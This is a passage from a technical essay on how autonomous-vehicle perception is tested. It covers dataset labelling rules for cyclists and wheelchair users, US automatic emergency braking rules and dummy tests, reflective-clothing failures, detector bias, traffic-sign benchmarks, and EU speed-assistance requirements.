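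Its instructions to annotators for labelling pedestrians and cyclists appear in full in *CorrMem* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026), which also reprints the person rule from Cityscapes. For the other Cityscapes classes, the table uses the definitions Cordts and colleagues gave their annotators. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) lists KITTI's classes but gives almost no rules for assigning them. The nuScenes entries come from its class list and from a copy of its data schema published by Supervisely, a data-labelling company.

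| Person | KITTI | Cityscapes | nuScenes | Waymo Open Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a bicycle | No rule given | Person, with the bicycle labelled separately | Presumably pedestrian, plus a bicycle marked as having no rider | Pedestrian, with the bicycle left unlabelled |
| Riding an e-scooter | No rule given, but Segways are "misc" | Rider | Personal mobility device | Pedestrian, in one box with the scooter |
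| Using a wheelchair | No rule given | Rider | Wheelchair, in one box with the person | Not mentioned in the pedestrian or cyclist rules |
| Riding a motorcycle | No rule given | Rider, with the motorcycle labelled separately | Motorcycle | Not mentioned in the pedestrian or cyclist rules, so presumably vehicle |
| Child on a tricycle | No rule given | Not named, but fits the definition of rider | Not settled by the class list | Cyclist |

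To choose between the labels "person" and "rider", Cityscapes annotators imagine that the human moves one metre and stops again. They label anyone who would walk that metre a "person", so someone standing beside a bicycle with both legs on the same side of it gets that label. They label anyone who relies on a device to move a "rider".

Waymo's annotators label someone as a cyclist once they are in the riding position, and as a pedestrian when they get off and walk. This helps forecasting, because the person's speed and likely path change at about the same time as the label. But the instructions put people on electric kick scooters in the pedestrian class, along with skateboarders. A detector that labels a scooter rider as a pedestrian is therefore correct on Waymo's data, although Abrecht and colleagues treat the same label as a mistake.

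Waymo's annotators label children on "wheeled toys" as cyclists but people on kick scooters as pedestrians, so a child on a kick scooter could reasonably be labelled as either. Wheelchair users probably fall under the general rule to label everyone recognisable as a pedestrian, but careful annotators could disagree.

Because of these differences, the same output from Uber's software could lower its cyclist or bicycle score on Waymo's data and raise it on nuScenes. Suppose the software outputs a single box labelled "bicycle" around Herzberg and her bicycle, and the tester treats "bicycle" as equivalent to Waymo's cyclist class. On Waymo's data, this counts as a missed pedestrian and a false cyclist detection. On nuScenes, the pedestrian is also missed, but the box can count as a correct detection of the bicycle, because the benchmark scores bicycles with and without riders as one class and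 accepts boxes whose centres are slightly off.

The same problem arises when developers train on one dataset and test on another. A detector trained on Cityscapes to label wheelchair users as riders could score lower on a dataset where they are labeled pedestrians, even if it detects them all. Testers should convert both sets of labels to a common scheme before counting such errors as failures of perception.

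### Correcting a model that breaks the labelling rules

Vats and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could follow Waymo's rules more closely by reusing its earlier corrections. In their system, one instance of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is given the rules and locates the people to outline, and a separate segmentation model draws the outlines. A second instance of Gemini checks the result against the rules and specifies any changes needed. If the changes fix a clear mistake, the system turns them into a short written lesson, such as an instruction to leave out reflections in shop windows.

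The system stores each lesson with a numerical description of the part of the image that caused the mistake. When part of a new image looks similar, the system adds the lesson to the model's instructions before the first attempt. It doesn't retrain the model, and it doesn't use the dataset's correct outlines to write the lessons.

For cyclists, the researchers used 30 Waymo images. The average overlap (IoU) on the first attempt was 29.2% without stored lessons and 40.6% with them. They averaged IoU by image, so an image with one distant cyclist counted as much as one with a large cyclist nearby. After the checking model had requested changes, the system with stored lessons was still 8.8 points ahead.

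Both versions had the full written rules, so the gain came from the lessons. Vats and colleagues suggest that the lessons helped with recurring decisions, such as whether to include the bicycle and whether a person is riding or dismounting. They don't break down the cyclist errors to confirm this, but such decisions can greatly affect IoU. If a rider covers 3,000 pixels and the bicycle 2,000, a perfect outline of the rider alone has an IoU of only 60% under Waymo's rule, which includes both. A model can therefore find a cyclist but still score low because it drew the wrong boundary.

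The test used only 30 images, so the size of the gain is uncertain, although the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Newer models may benefit less. In a larger test on pedestrians, stored lessons raised the first-attempt IoU of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 5.0 points, from 73.9% to 78.9%. OpenAI's more recent GPT-6.1 Terra scored 83.9% without the lessons and gained only 1.3 points with them. The researchers did not test GPT-6.1 Terra on cyclists.

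The dataset's labels do not always follow Waymo's instructions either. For their main test, Vats and colleagues filtered out images whose labels broke the instructions, then selected 101 of the rest. Without this filtering, a model that followed the instructions perfectly would lose points wherever an annotator had not.

### How little data there is on wheelchair users and e-scooter riders

Wheelchair users and people on small electric vehicles are very rare in commonly used driving datasets. nuScenes contains 208,240 boxes for adults but only 503 for wheelchairs and 395 for personal mobility devices, the class that includes e-scooters. Objects in nuScenes are labeled twice a second, so the wheelchair boxes are equivalent to a little over four minutes of one wheelchair in view.

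The available detection results are hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues' long-tail test groups e-scooters with skateboards and Segways in its scores for personal mobility devices. Those scores also do not show how often the detectors found a rider but labelled them as a pedestrian. The test gives no score for wheelchair users.

More labelled images would help, but it would still be unclear which class these people belong to. A wheelchair user can move at walking pace along a pavement or faster along a road, and an e-scooter rider can step off and become a pedestrian within a second. A tester who stages crossings and scores the warning time does not have to class a wheelchair user as either a pedestrian or a rider. The tester still has to include wheelchair users in the crossings, and vary their speed and direction enough to catch software that predicts they will move like someone on foot.

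## Pedestrian tests and the people, clothes and light they cover

Regulators and rating organisations already stage road crossings with dummies to test automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. They have to decide whom the dummies represent, what they wear and how much light falls on them. The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), tests with dummies that represent adults and a child, but none that represent a cyclist, a motorcyclist or a wheelchair user.

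The rule also applies to self-driving cars. Zoox, a robotaxi developer, asked for an exemption because it thought the requirements were aimed at human drivers. NHTSA refused, and expects self-driving cars to be able to identify an imminent crash and brake in time.

### What the US rule tests

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) covers cars, vans and light trucks up to 4,536 kg. Automatic braking for pedestrians must work at all speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, but the track tests only go up to 65 km/h.

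The table lists the track tests and how many of six recent car models avoided the dummy at each test's top speed when NHTSA tried them in 2023. The overlap is how far across the front of the car the dummy would be at impact, as a share of the car's width.

| Test | Car speed, km/h | Daylight | Dark, low beams | Dark, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks across, 25% overlap | 10–60 | 3 of 6 | Not in the rule | Not in the rule |
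| Adult walks across, 50% overlap | 10–60 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Adult runs across from the left | 10–60 | 4 of 6 | Not in the rule | Not in the rule |
| Child crosses from behind other vehicles | 10–50 | 3 of 6 | Not in the rule | Not in the rule |
| Adult stands in the road | 10–55 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Adult walks along the road | 10–65 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Only the Toyota Corolla Hybrid avoided the dummy at the top test speed in all 12 conditions. The Nissan Pathfinder hit the adult dummy walking along the road at every speed tested in the dark, with either headlamp setting. The figures may slightly overstate performance because they use the highest speed at which a car avoided the dummy, and NHTSA notes that some cars hit it at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds.

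The 25% overlap is harder because the dummy spends less time in front of the car. On a car 1.8 m wide, the difference between 25% and 50% overlap is 45 cm, which someone walking at 5 km/h covers in about a third of a second. A car travelling at 60 km/h moves more than 5 m in that time. NHTSA left the 25% overlap out of the night tests because it considered the test impracticable at the relevant speeds.

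A car passes only if it does not touch the dummy, and it gets no second attempt. If runs were independent, a car with a 99% chance of avoiding the dummy in each run would still have about a 40% chance of hitting it at least once in 50 runs. Manufacturers had asked for more leeway. Honda, for example, wanted NHTSA to allow impacts of up to 15 km/h in tests between 50 and 65 km/h, because severe injuries are unlikely below that impact speed. NHTSA replied that hitting a pedestrian isn't acceptable when existing technology can prevent it.

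Manufacturers also warned of false alarms. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 0.7 g needs about 20 m to stop, so it has to start braking 1.2 seconds before it would hit the dummy. At that point in the 25% test, the dummy is still more than a metre outside the path of a car 1.8 m wide. The software has to predict that the person will keep walking, but a real person might see the car and stop. In the rule's two tests for unnecessary braking, the car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. Neither test includes a person waiting at the kerb, so a car could pass every test and still brake for people who don't intend to cross.

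### Light and the missing night test for children

In the dark tests, ambient light may not exceed 0.2 lux, roughly moonlight with a little stray light from buildings. The daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day. Several manufacturers wanted NHTSA to test with adaptive headlamps, which adjust the beam automatically, or with street lighting. NHTSA insisted on separate tests with low and high beams because drivers may not use the adaptive setting and rarely use high beams. IIHS observed 3,200 vehicles with no other traffic nearby, and only 18% had their high beams on.

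The rule has no night test with a child, either in plain view or emerging from behind a vehicle. NHTSA considers the second case very rare. In the 2023 results, all six models avoided an adult at 60 km/h, but three avoided a child only up to 40 km/h with the same overlap. The child was hidden at first and the adult was not, so the results don't show whether children are harder for these cars to detect. A test with the child in the open, or with an adult behind the same vehicles, would separate the effect of size from the effect of the obstruction.

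NHTSA chose these situations mainly by how many people die in them. It estimates that they cover 90% of fatal pedestrian crashes but only 52% of all pedestrian crashes. Most of the difference comes from turning cars, for which the rule has no test. Turning cars are involved in about 48% of pedestrian crashes but only about 5% of deaths.

NHTSA sometimes kept a test even when it covered few deaths. The main US carmakers' association argued that people standing still account for fewer than 5% of deaths in the dark. That share came to 479 deaths between 2014 and 2021, about 60 a year, and NHTSA kept the test that covers them.

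### Why the rule leaves out cyclists

Many organisations, including the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, asked NHTSA to add cyclists and motorcyclists. NHTSA answered that it did not yet know enough. In preliminary tests, it had found problems with the design of the bicycle and motorcycle dummies and with how they affected the cars under test. It is continuing the research and may add these road users later.

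This objection concerns the available test equipment, not the importance of cyclists. US law requires a vehicle safety standard to be practicable and objective, so a dummy that reflects radar differently from a real bicycle could make the result hard to defend. Advocates also asked for tests to cover people with disabilities and older adults who walk more slowly than 5 km/h. NHTSA declined to add slower dummies for a different reason. It expects a car that avoids a faster pedestrian to avoid a slower one too, since the slower one is in view for longer.

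That argument is reasonable for speed, but it doesn't cover appearance. A person using a walking frame differs from the dummy in outline as well as speed. Streetsblog NYC's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) lists people who use wheelchairs, walkers, canes and scooters among those the rule does not specifically include.

The rule's performance requirements cover only pedestrians and vehicles ahead, so a car can comply without ever braking for a bicycle. The rule's wording could suggest otherwise, because it defines AEB as a system that detects imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users". Porsche and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to replace "road users" with "pedestrian" to match the tests. NHTSA kept the broader term but confirmed the narrower scope of the requirements.

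### A deadline that may move to 2031

Manufacturers have to comply by September 1, 2029, and small-volume manufacturers a year later. NHTSA amended the rule in November 2024, correcting an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian. A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the US law firm Nelson Mullins.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 1, 2031. The 2029 date remains in force for now because the change is still a proposal, open for public comment for 60 days after publication. The headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, wrongly suggests that the delay is settled.

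The agency's stated reason is that the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024, NHTSA had cited the Corolla's results as evidence that the requirements were achievable. Both statements can be true, since one model can meet a standard that most others still fail.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US safety group, called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes its complaint that the government is at the same time speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that cars avoided the pedestrian dummy at night in 60% of the motoring organisation AAA's tests in 2025, up from none in 2019. That progress still leaves them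 far from meeting a rule that allows no contact.

### UN Regulation 152 and Euro NCAP

UN Regulation 152 is the corresponding legal standard in the European Union and many other countries. Euro NCAP, a European organisation, has no legal power, but its star ratings for safety influence buyers and therefore manufacturers.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Adults and a child | Yes | Adults and children |
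| Cyclists | No | Yes, in later versions | Yes |
| Motorcyclists | No | No | Yes |
| Pedestrian tests in the dark | Yes, with adults | No | Yes |
| If the car hits the dummy | It fails | It can still pass the faster tests if it has slowed enough | It loses points |

In the UN pedestrian test, the car travels at up to 60 km/h and a dummy crosses at walking pace. The dummy's position corresponds to the 50% overlap in the US rule. Euro NCAP tests at speeds similar to those in the US rule, uses overlaps of 25, 50 and 75%, and also tests turning cars. NHTSA cites the many cars that earn full marks from Euro NCAP as evidence that its own requirements are practicable.

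European testers were therefore able to use cyclist and motorcyclist dummies while NHTSA was still studying them. A slightly unrealistic dummy matters less in a rating, where a car may unfairly lose a few points, than under FMVSS 127, where the manufacturer could not legally sell the car. The UN regulation is also a law and covers cyclists, but it allows some impacts, so a flaw in the dummy matters less to a manufacturer. NHTSA's no-contact condition is stricter, but it probably makes new kinds of road user harder to add.

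### A test with reflective clothing

All these tests use dummies with a standard appearance. IIHS normally dresses its dummies in a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey (2025), who work at IIHS, changed the clothes in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three small SUVs from model year 2023 at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night.

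The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, black with a highly reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk had no lighting, 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux. The dummy crossed from either the near side or the far side, with an overlap of 25%. The cars used low beams, except in a few runs with the black outfit and no road lighting.

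In 167 runs, the cars hit the dummy 59% of the time. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Subaru Forester only once in 53 (2%). The next table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average speed reduction with low beams. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
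|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Mazda's results at 20 lux are the clearest evidence that the strips themselves caused the failure. When the dummy wore plain black, the car slowed by 84%, so it would have hit the dummy at about 6 km/h. With strips added to the same clothes, the car hit the dummy at 40 km/h without slowing.

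Smaller differences are less reliable because each figure is based on only about four to six runs, two or three from each side. This may be why the Honda seems to have done better with a white outfit at 10 lux than at 20. The Forester's 82% also seems to come from its one collision rather than an average, since IIHS reports that the car slowed by more than 80% even in that run. But neither the Honda nor the Mazda reacted to the strips in any run at any light level, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

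Three models are too few to show how common the problem is. AAA ran tests with the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear. The results at night also varied widely, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal.

IIHS's standard night-time test had not revealed the weakness. IIHS had rated the CR-V's night-time braking "advanced" and the Forester's "superior", the top rating, but had not rated the CX-5. It has also found that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, where people have most reason to wear reflective clothing.

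### Why visible clothing can defeat a detector

Retroreflective strips send light back towards its source. A camera behind the windscreen is close enough to the headlamps to receive a strong reflection, while the black cloth between the strips stays dark. In the image, the person may appear as separate bright bars.

Reflective strips on the wrists, knees and ankles help drivers notice a pedestrian because people recognise how a walking body moves. A detector that relies mostly on the shape in each image does not get this benefit. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the Honda and Mazda systems may have seen separate segments instead of a complete human form. This would fit Kamann and Rother's finding that a segmentation network recognised people mainly by their outline, although that network was not used in the cars.

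Too few training images of people in reflective clothing could cause the same failure, as could bright strips upsetting the camera's exposure. The experiment doesn't show which cause was responsible, because the researchers measured only the car's speed, not what its software detected. Recordings of the detector's output would show whether it missed the dummy, mislabeled it or detected it with too little confidence for the car to brake.

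Radar did not solve the problem. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that ignored the strips had it. That car's software may have braked only if the camera confirmed that an object was a pedestrian, which would help prevent false alarms but make the whole system depend on the camera.

The strips in the experiment were on black clothing, but road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow fabric, which might keep the wearer's outline whole. Kidd and Spivey leave this question for future research, so their results do not show that cars fail to detect road workers in standard safety clothing. The results also do not suggest that pedestrians should wear black, since human drivers still do most of the braking.

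### Miss rates by age, skin tone and sex

When NHTSA asked for comments on its rule, many members of the public wrote that children, people with dark skin and wheelchair users were particularly at risk. Dummy tests provide little evidence about this because the dummies represent few kinds of people. Collections of street photographs include many more.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. They labelled the age group of 20,115 pedestrians, the sex of 16,070 and the skin tone of 3,513. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and at night they missed women more often than men.

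The skin tone result is less settled. An early version of the study reported that detectors found light-skinned people about 7.5 percentage points more often than dark-skinned people, and that the gap grew in dim, low-contrast scenes. The published version emphasizes age instead. The skin tone comparison also had by far the fewest labels, probably because annotators can judge skin tone only when a person is close and well lit. If so, the comparison underrepresents people who are far away or in deep shadow, whom detectors are most likely to miss.

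Part of the gap between children and adults could come from size. The height of a person in an image is roughly

h = f × H / Z

where H is the person's real height, Z their distance and f the focal length of the camera in pixels. With f = 1,000, an adult 1.75 m tall at 30 m is 58 pixels high and a child of 1.15 m is 38 pixels high. The adult would have to be 46 m away to look as small.

This could produce a large gap even if a detector treated children and adults of equal pixel height identically. Suppose it misses 40% of people below 50 pixels and 10% of taller ones. If 70% of the children in the data are below 50 pixels, but only 30% of the adults, the miss rates are

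Children: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

Adults: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

The 12-point difference is due entirely to size. A tester can check whether size explains such a gap by comparing children and adults within narrow ranges of pixel height. If the gap disappears, a camera with higher resolution would help most. If it remains, the detector probably needs more training images of children.

But comparing miss rates at equal pixel height doesn't measure danger. A car has to stop for a child 30 m away just as it does for an adult 30 m away, yet this comparison matches the child with an adult at 46 m, who looks equally tall in the image. Testers should therefore report miss rates at equal distance to measure the risk, and at equal pixel height to find its cause.

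The gap between women and men at night could also reflect differences in clothing, distance and street lighting between the two groups in the photographs. Kidd and Spivey's results show how much clothing alone can matter. Matching the groups on these factors would help, but each added factor leaves fewer people to compare. A staged test can avoid this problem by changing only the dummy's size, clothing or skin colour.

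The eight detectors were research models, so their miss rates don't measure how often production cars hit children. A detector also gets many chances to find a person as a car approaches. If it misses a child at 40 m but finds the same child at 30 m, a test on single photographs records a miss, although a slow car would still have time to stop.

### What a standard dummy gains and loses

A standard dummy allows two laboratories to run the same test and get comparable results. The experiment with the Honda suggests that the same car might nearly stop for a dummy in a white coat but barely slow for one in black. The specifications are therefore detailed. To reduce noise in the measurement of the dummy's radar reflection, NHTSA changed it from a reading at one height to an average over three.

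NHTSA argues for standardised dummies partly on legal grounds. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so they need to know in advance which dummies the agency will use. A failed test can lead to enforcement, so the agency must be able to show that the car caused the failure, not an unusual dummy. Dummies also allow tests at speeds that would be too dangerous with people.

Using standard dummies limits what the tests cover. Kidd and Spivey warn that it may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for those dummies, which would make results better on the track than on the road. They recommend that testing organisations add clothing that changes the dummy's visibility and apparent shape.

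A test can include more variety without becoming less repeatable, because a laboratory can specify a jacket with reflective strips as exactly as a black shirt. NHTSA already accepts a similar argument for varying speed and braking. Honda asked it to replace the range of braking rates for the vehicle ahead with a few fixed values, and NHTSA refused because some cars did well at both ends of a range but inconsistently in the middle. A car that does well with a dummy in black may likewise perform inconsistently when the dummy wears other clothes.

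The extra testing is a more serious objection. Using four outfits would increase the number of pedestrian conditions in the US rule from 12 to 48, before the tester varies the speed. NHTSA could limit its own work by choosing one outfit for each run from a published list, as it can already choose any speed within the published range. Manufacturers would still have to make sure their cars brake for every outfit on the list.

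## Traffic signs as one class or hundreds

A pedestrian test can end once the car has braked for the dummy. With a traffic sign, detection is only the start, because the car still has to work out what the sign requires. Suppose a 50 km/h sign at a motorway exit applies only to lorries, only in the exit lane and only between 7 am and 5 pm. A self-driving car has to complete four tasks to respond correctly:

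1. Find the sign in the camera image or lidar data.
2. Read its type, which here means a limit of 50 and not 60 or 80.
3. Decide which lanes and vehicles it applies to.
4. Decide whether it is in force now.

A test with a single "traffic sign" class measures only how well a system locates signs. A system could draw a perfect box around every sign, misread every 50 speed limit as 80, and still get an average precision (AP) of 100.

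### Benchmarks with one sign class or none

*Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) describes a European driving dataset with 156 types of sign. The paper also mentions the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which has 313 types from around the world. The datasets in earlier sections have much shorter lists. The Waymo entry in the table comes from *Perception*, Waymo's official description of its dataset.

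| Dataset | Sign classes |
|---|---|
| KITTI | None |
| nuScenes | None |
| Cityscapes | One |
| Waymo Open Dataset | One for lidar boxes, none for camera boxes |
| Zenseact Open Dataset | 156 |
| Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset | 313 |

Even Waymo's single sign class does not count towards the dataset's main detection ranking. According to Waymo's *3D Detection*, which sets out the rules, the ranking uses the ALL_NS setting, which covers all object types except signs. The score averages AP across vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, using a version of AP that also takes into account each object's predicted heading.

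A detector that scores 80 on vehicles, 75 on pedestrians and 70 on cyclists gets a ranking score of 75, the average of the three, whether it finds every sign or none. With signs as a fourth class, its score would be 81 if it found every sign and 56 if it found none.

Leaving signs out of a test based largely on lidar is defensible, since a box around a metal plate reveals little about what is printed on it. But without signs in the test, a high rank is no evidence that a detector can handle them. The ranking also doesn't measure how well Waymo's own robotaxis read signs, because it covers detectors that researchers submit.

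### Common and rare signs in the Zenseact data

The Zenseact dataset contains 446,000 labelled signs from 14 European countries. Alibeigi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to identify each sign's type. This tests reading, the second of the four tasks.

They report two versions of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

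Micro F1 pools all signs. When every sign gets exactly one label, it equals the share of signs that the network classifies correctly, which was 95.4%. Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all sign types equally, was 78.5%. Average accuracy was 93.4% on the ten most common types and 65.4% on the ten rarest.

These ten were not the rarest types in the dataset, because Alibeigi and colleagues left out every type with fewer than ten signs in the validation data. If the network did worse on the excluded types, as the trend suggests, the macro score is too high. Suppose the rule removed 36 of the 156 types and the network's F1 on those was 50%. The macro score over all types would then be

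(120 × 78.5 + 36 × 50) / 156 = 71.9%

Excluding rare sign types makes statistical sense because a score based on so few signs is very uncertain. Testers could instead keep these signs and pool them. For example, 36 rare types with five examples each would give 180 signs, enough for a useful estimate of how often the network misreads a rare sign, but not of which types it misreads.

The same paper reports that nearly half of the object classes it analysed scored an AP below 10% in 3D detection. The classes analysed were objects such as cars, wheelchairs and strollers, not the 156 types of sign. The low scores are partly due to distance, since the test extended to 250 m and the detector's mAP fell from 33% within 50 m to 1% beyond 150 m.

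A long list of signs also dilutes each type's effect on the average score. If a test averaged 156 types equally, a complete failure on stop signs would lower the mean by at most 0.64 points. Testers could group signs by what the car has to do. Confusing two signs that both require a stop would then count as harmless, as Abrecht and colleagues suggest. Grouping by appearance would be a mistake, because it would put speed limits of 30 and 80 in the same class.

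### Models that find signs but misread them

The Zenseact results date from 2023 and come from a simple baseline. *From Steering to Pedalling* (Nakka and Nakka, February 2026) tests more than 30 much newer vision-language models. Nakka and Nakka photographed streets in Munich from a cyclist's viewpoint and wrote 2,009 multiple-choice questions about 695 images. Because the models and images differ, the scores are not directly comparable with Zenseact's, but the benchmark tests finding, reading and assigning signs separately.

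The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them. The third column of scores shows how often the model picks the lane meant for cyclists, and the last shows how often it correctly says whether a cyclist may continue in a marked lane.

| Model | Find the sign | Read the sign | Pick the lane | May the cyclist proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.3 | 13.5 | 36.9 | 51.2 |
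| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.0 | 83.8 | 72.6 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 59.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 89.3 | 81.1 | 58.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 97.6 | 74.1 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (specialised for driving) | 79.3 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 70.4 |

The smaller Qwen model found almost every sign but picked the correct lane no more often than chance. It would have scored higher than GPT-5.1 on a test that treated all signs as one class.

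Guessing is easier in some columns than in others, so the raw percentages understate the differences between tasks. One correction is to calculate how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score the model closes:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance)

For Gemini, this gives 98% for finding signs, 81% for reading them and 57% for picking the lane.

Most of the reading errors do not seem to come from failing to find the sign. When Nakka and Nakka drew a box around the sign in a separate set of questions, Gemini read 82.4% correctly, about the same as without a box. They describe models that mistook a prohibition for permission, and others that read every sign at a junction correctly but assigned one to the wrong lane. Models tended to link a sign to the lane nearest its pole, which is not always the lane it applies to.

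The scores in the last column are probably too high. Dolphins, an older driving model, read signs at close to chance level (16.2%) but correctly answered 70.8% of the questions about whether to proceed. It may have favoured whichever answer was more often right. A tester could check for this by balancing the two answers, or by showing the same street with a different sign.

The benchmark has only 157 questions about picking the lane, so Gemini's score of 72.6 has a margin of error of about 7 points. All the images come from one city on quiet days, and many of the signs are specific to cyclists. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. None of the eight tasks covers whether a sign is in force at a particular time.

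### Stop signs in fog, behind obstacles and after vandalism

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested a single type of sign in far more conditions. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph in about 2,000 combinations of weather, light and obstruction. In some runs, a tree or a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. In others, the sign had graffiti or its colours and texture had changed.

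Five detectors each gave a confidence that a stop sign was present. The researchers calculated the mean and used the standard deviation to measure disagreement. They considered the system safe if the mean reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance and did not drop below 0.75 afterward.

Fog and a low sun reduced performance more than the other weather and light settings, which is consistent with the loss of signs in the darkened Cityscapes images. Obstruction could be just as serious, even in clear weather. With an ambulance hiding part of the sign, mean confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance of 25.55 m and did not pass 0.75 until the car was within 13.55 m. With an altered sign in bright light, mean confidence was about 0.40 at the stopping distance and became reliably high only at about 8 m.

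Disagreement between detectors can indicate a problem when some find the sign and others miss it. If three detectors give a confidence of 0.9 and two give 0, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44. But if all five give 0, the standard deviation is 0, the same as if all five give 1. When a person partly blocked the sign from a real car moving at 25 mph, all five detectors gave a confidence near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat low disagreement as reassuring only when mean confidence is high.

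The stopping distance comes from

d = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a reaction time of 1 second, d is about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The researchers kept the dry figure for the simulated rain, so a run that they counted as safe could still have left a real car too little room to stop.

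The detectors were general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs, and the simulator's images are not fully realistic. The results are therefore better evidence of which conditions are difficult than of how often a production car would miss a stop sign.

In another real-world run, at 10 mph, mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 m from the sign, then recovered by about 7 m. Software that remembered the sign would have kept braking during the drop, but software that treated each image separately might have stopped.

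### Altered signs and production cars

Some production cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears from view. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed a sign to four cars from model years 2023 and 2024 for one to three seconds, then hid it for up to a minute. Three of the cars retained the sign until they had passed its position.

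The researchers mainly wanted to know whether deliberately altered signs that defeat detectors in the laboratory also defeat the systems in cars. They recreated three published attacks designed to make a system miss a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models other than the ones the attacks were designed for. On the production cars, only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, car and sign (6.7%) worked.

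Both successful attacks involved stop signs on the same car, which missed the sign in all three runs of each attack, so the 6.7% average does not mean that every car has a small weakness. The same car read every altered speed limit correctly. A single score for "traffic signs" would have hidden its complete failure to detect stop signs, a safety-critical function, under two of the attacks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is one major reason for the low success rate. A car that remembers signs overlooks one only if it misses it at every opportunity. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. Differences between the detectors must also matter.

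Memory changes how testers should interpret ordinary errors as well. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to read a sign and misses it half the time. The chance of missing it altogether is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. But if the system has a 1% chance of a false reading each time, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

and the car may then retain the false reading. Real errors in successive images are not independent, so both figures are only illustrative. They still show why a score based on single images can exaggerate the danger of misses and understate the danger of false readings.

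The tests took place on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, with three runs per combination. They don't show how the cars would cope with altered signs at normal speeds or at night.

### How the EU tests speed-limit reading

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) shows the driver the current speed limit and, when the car exceeds it, either warns the driver or slows the car. It has been compulsory in new cars sold in the European Union since 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets tests for ISA that cover much more than detecting a sign.

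The system must report the correct speed limit within two seconds of passing a numerical sign. On a road test, it must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road (urban, non-urban and motorway). Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, says the test is 400 km long, with at least 15% of it driven at night.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) lists the signs used in each country and the speed that a vehicle's system should report for each one. It gives separate values for six categories of vehicle, so a limit for lorries should not produce a warning in a car. Under the annex, a sign applies if it covers at least one lane of the carriageway, so the system apparently does not have to work out whether that includes the vehicle's own lane.

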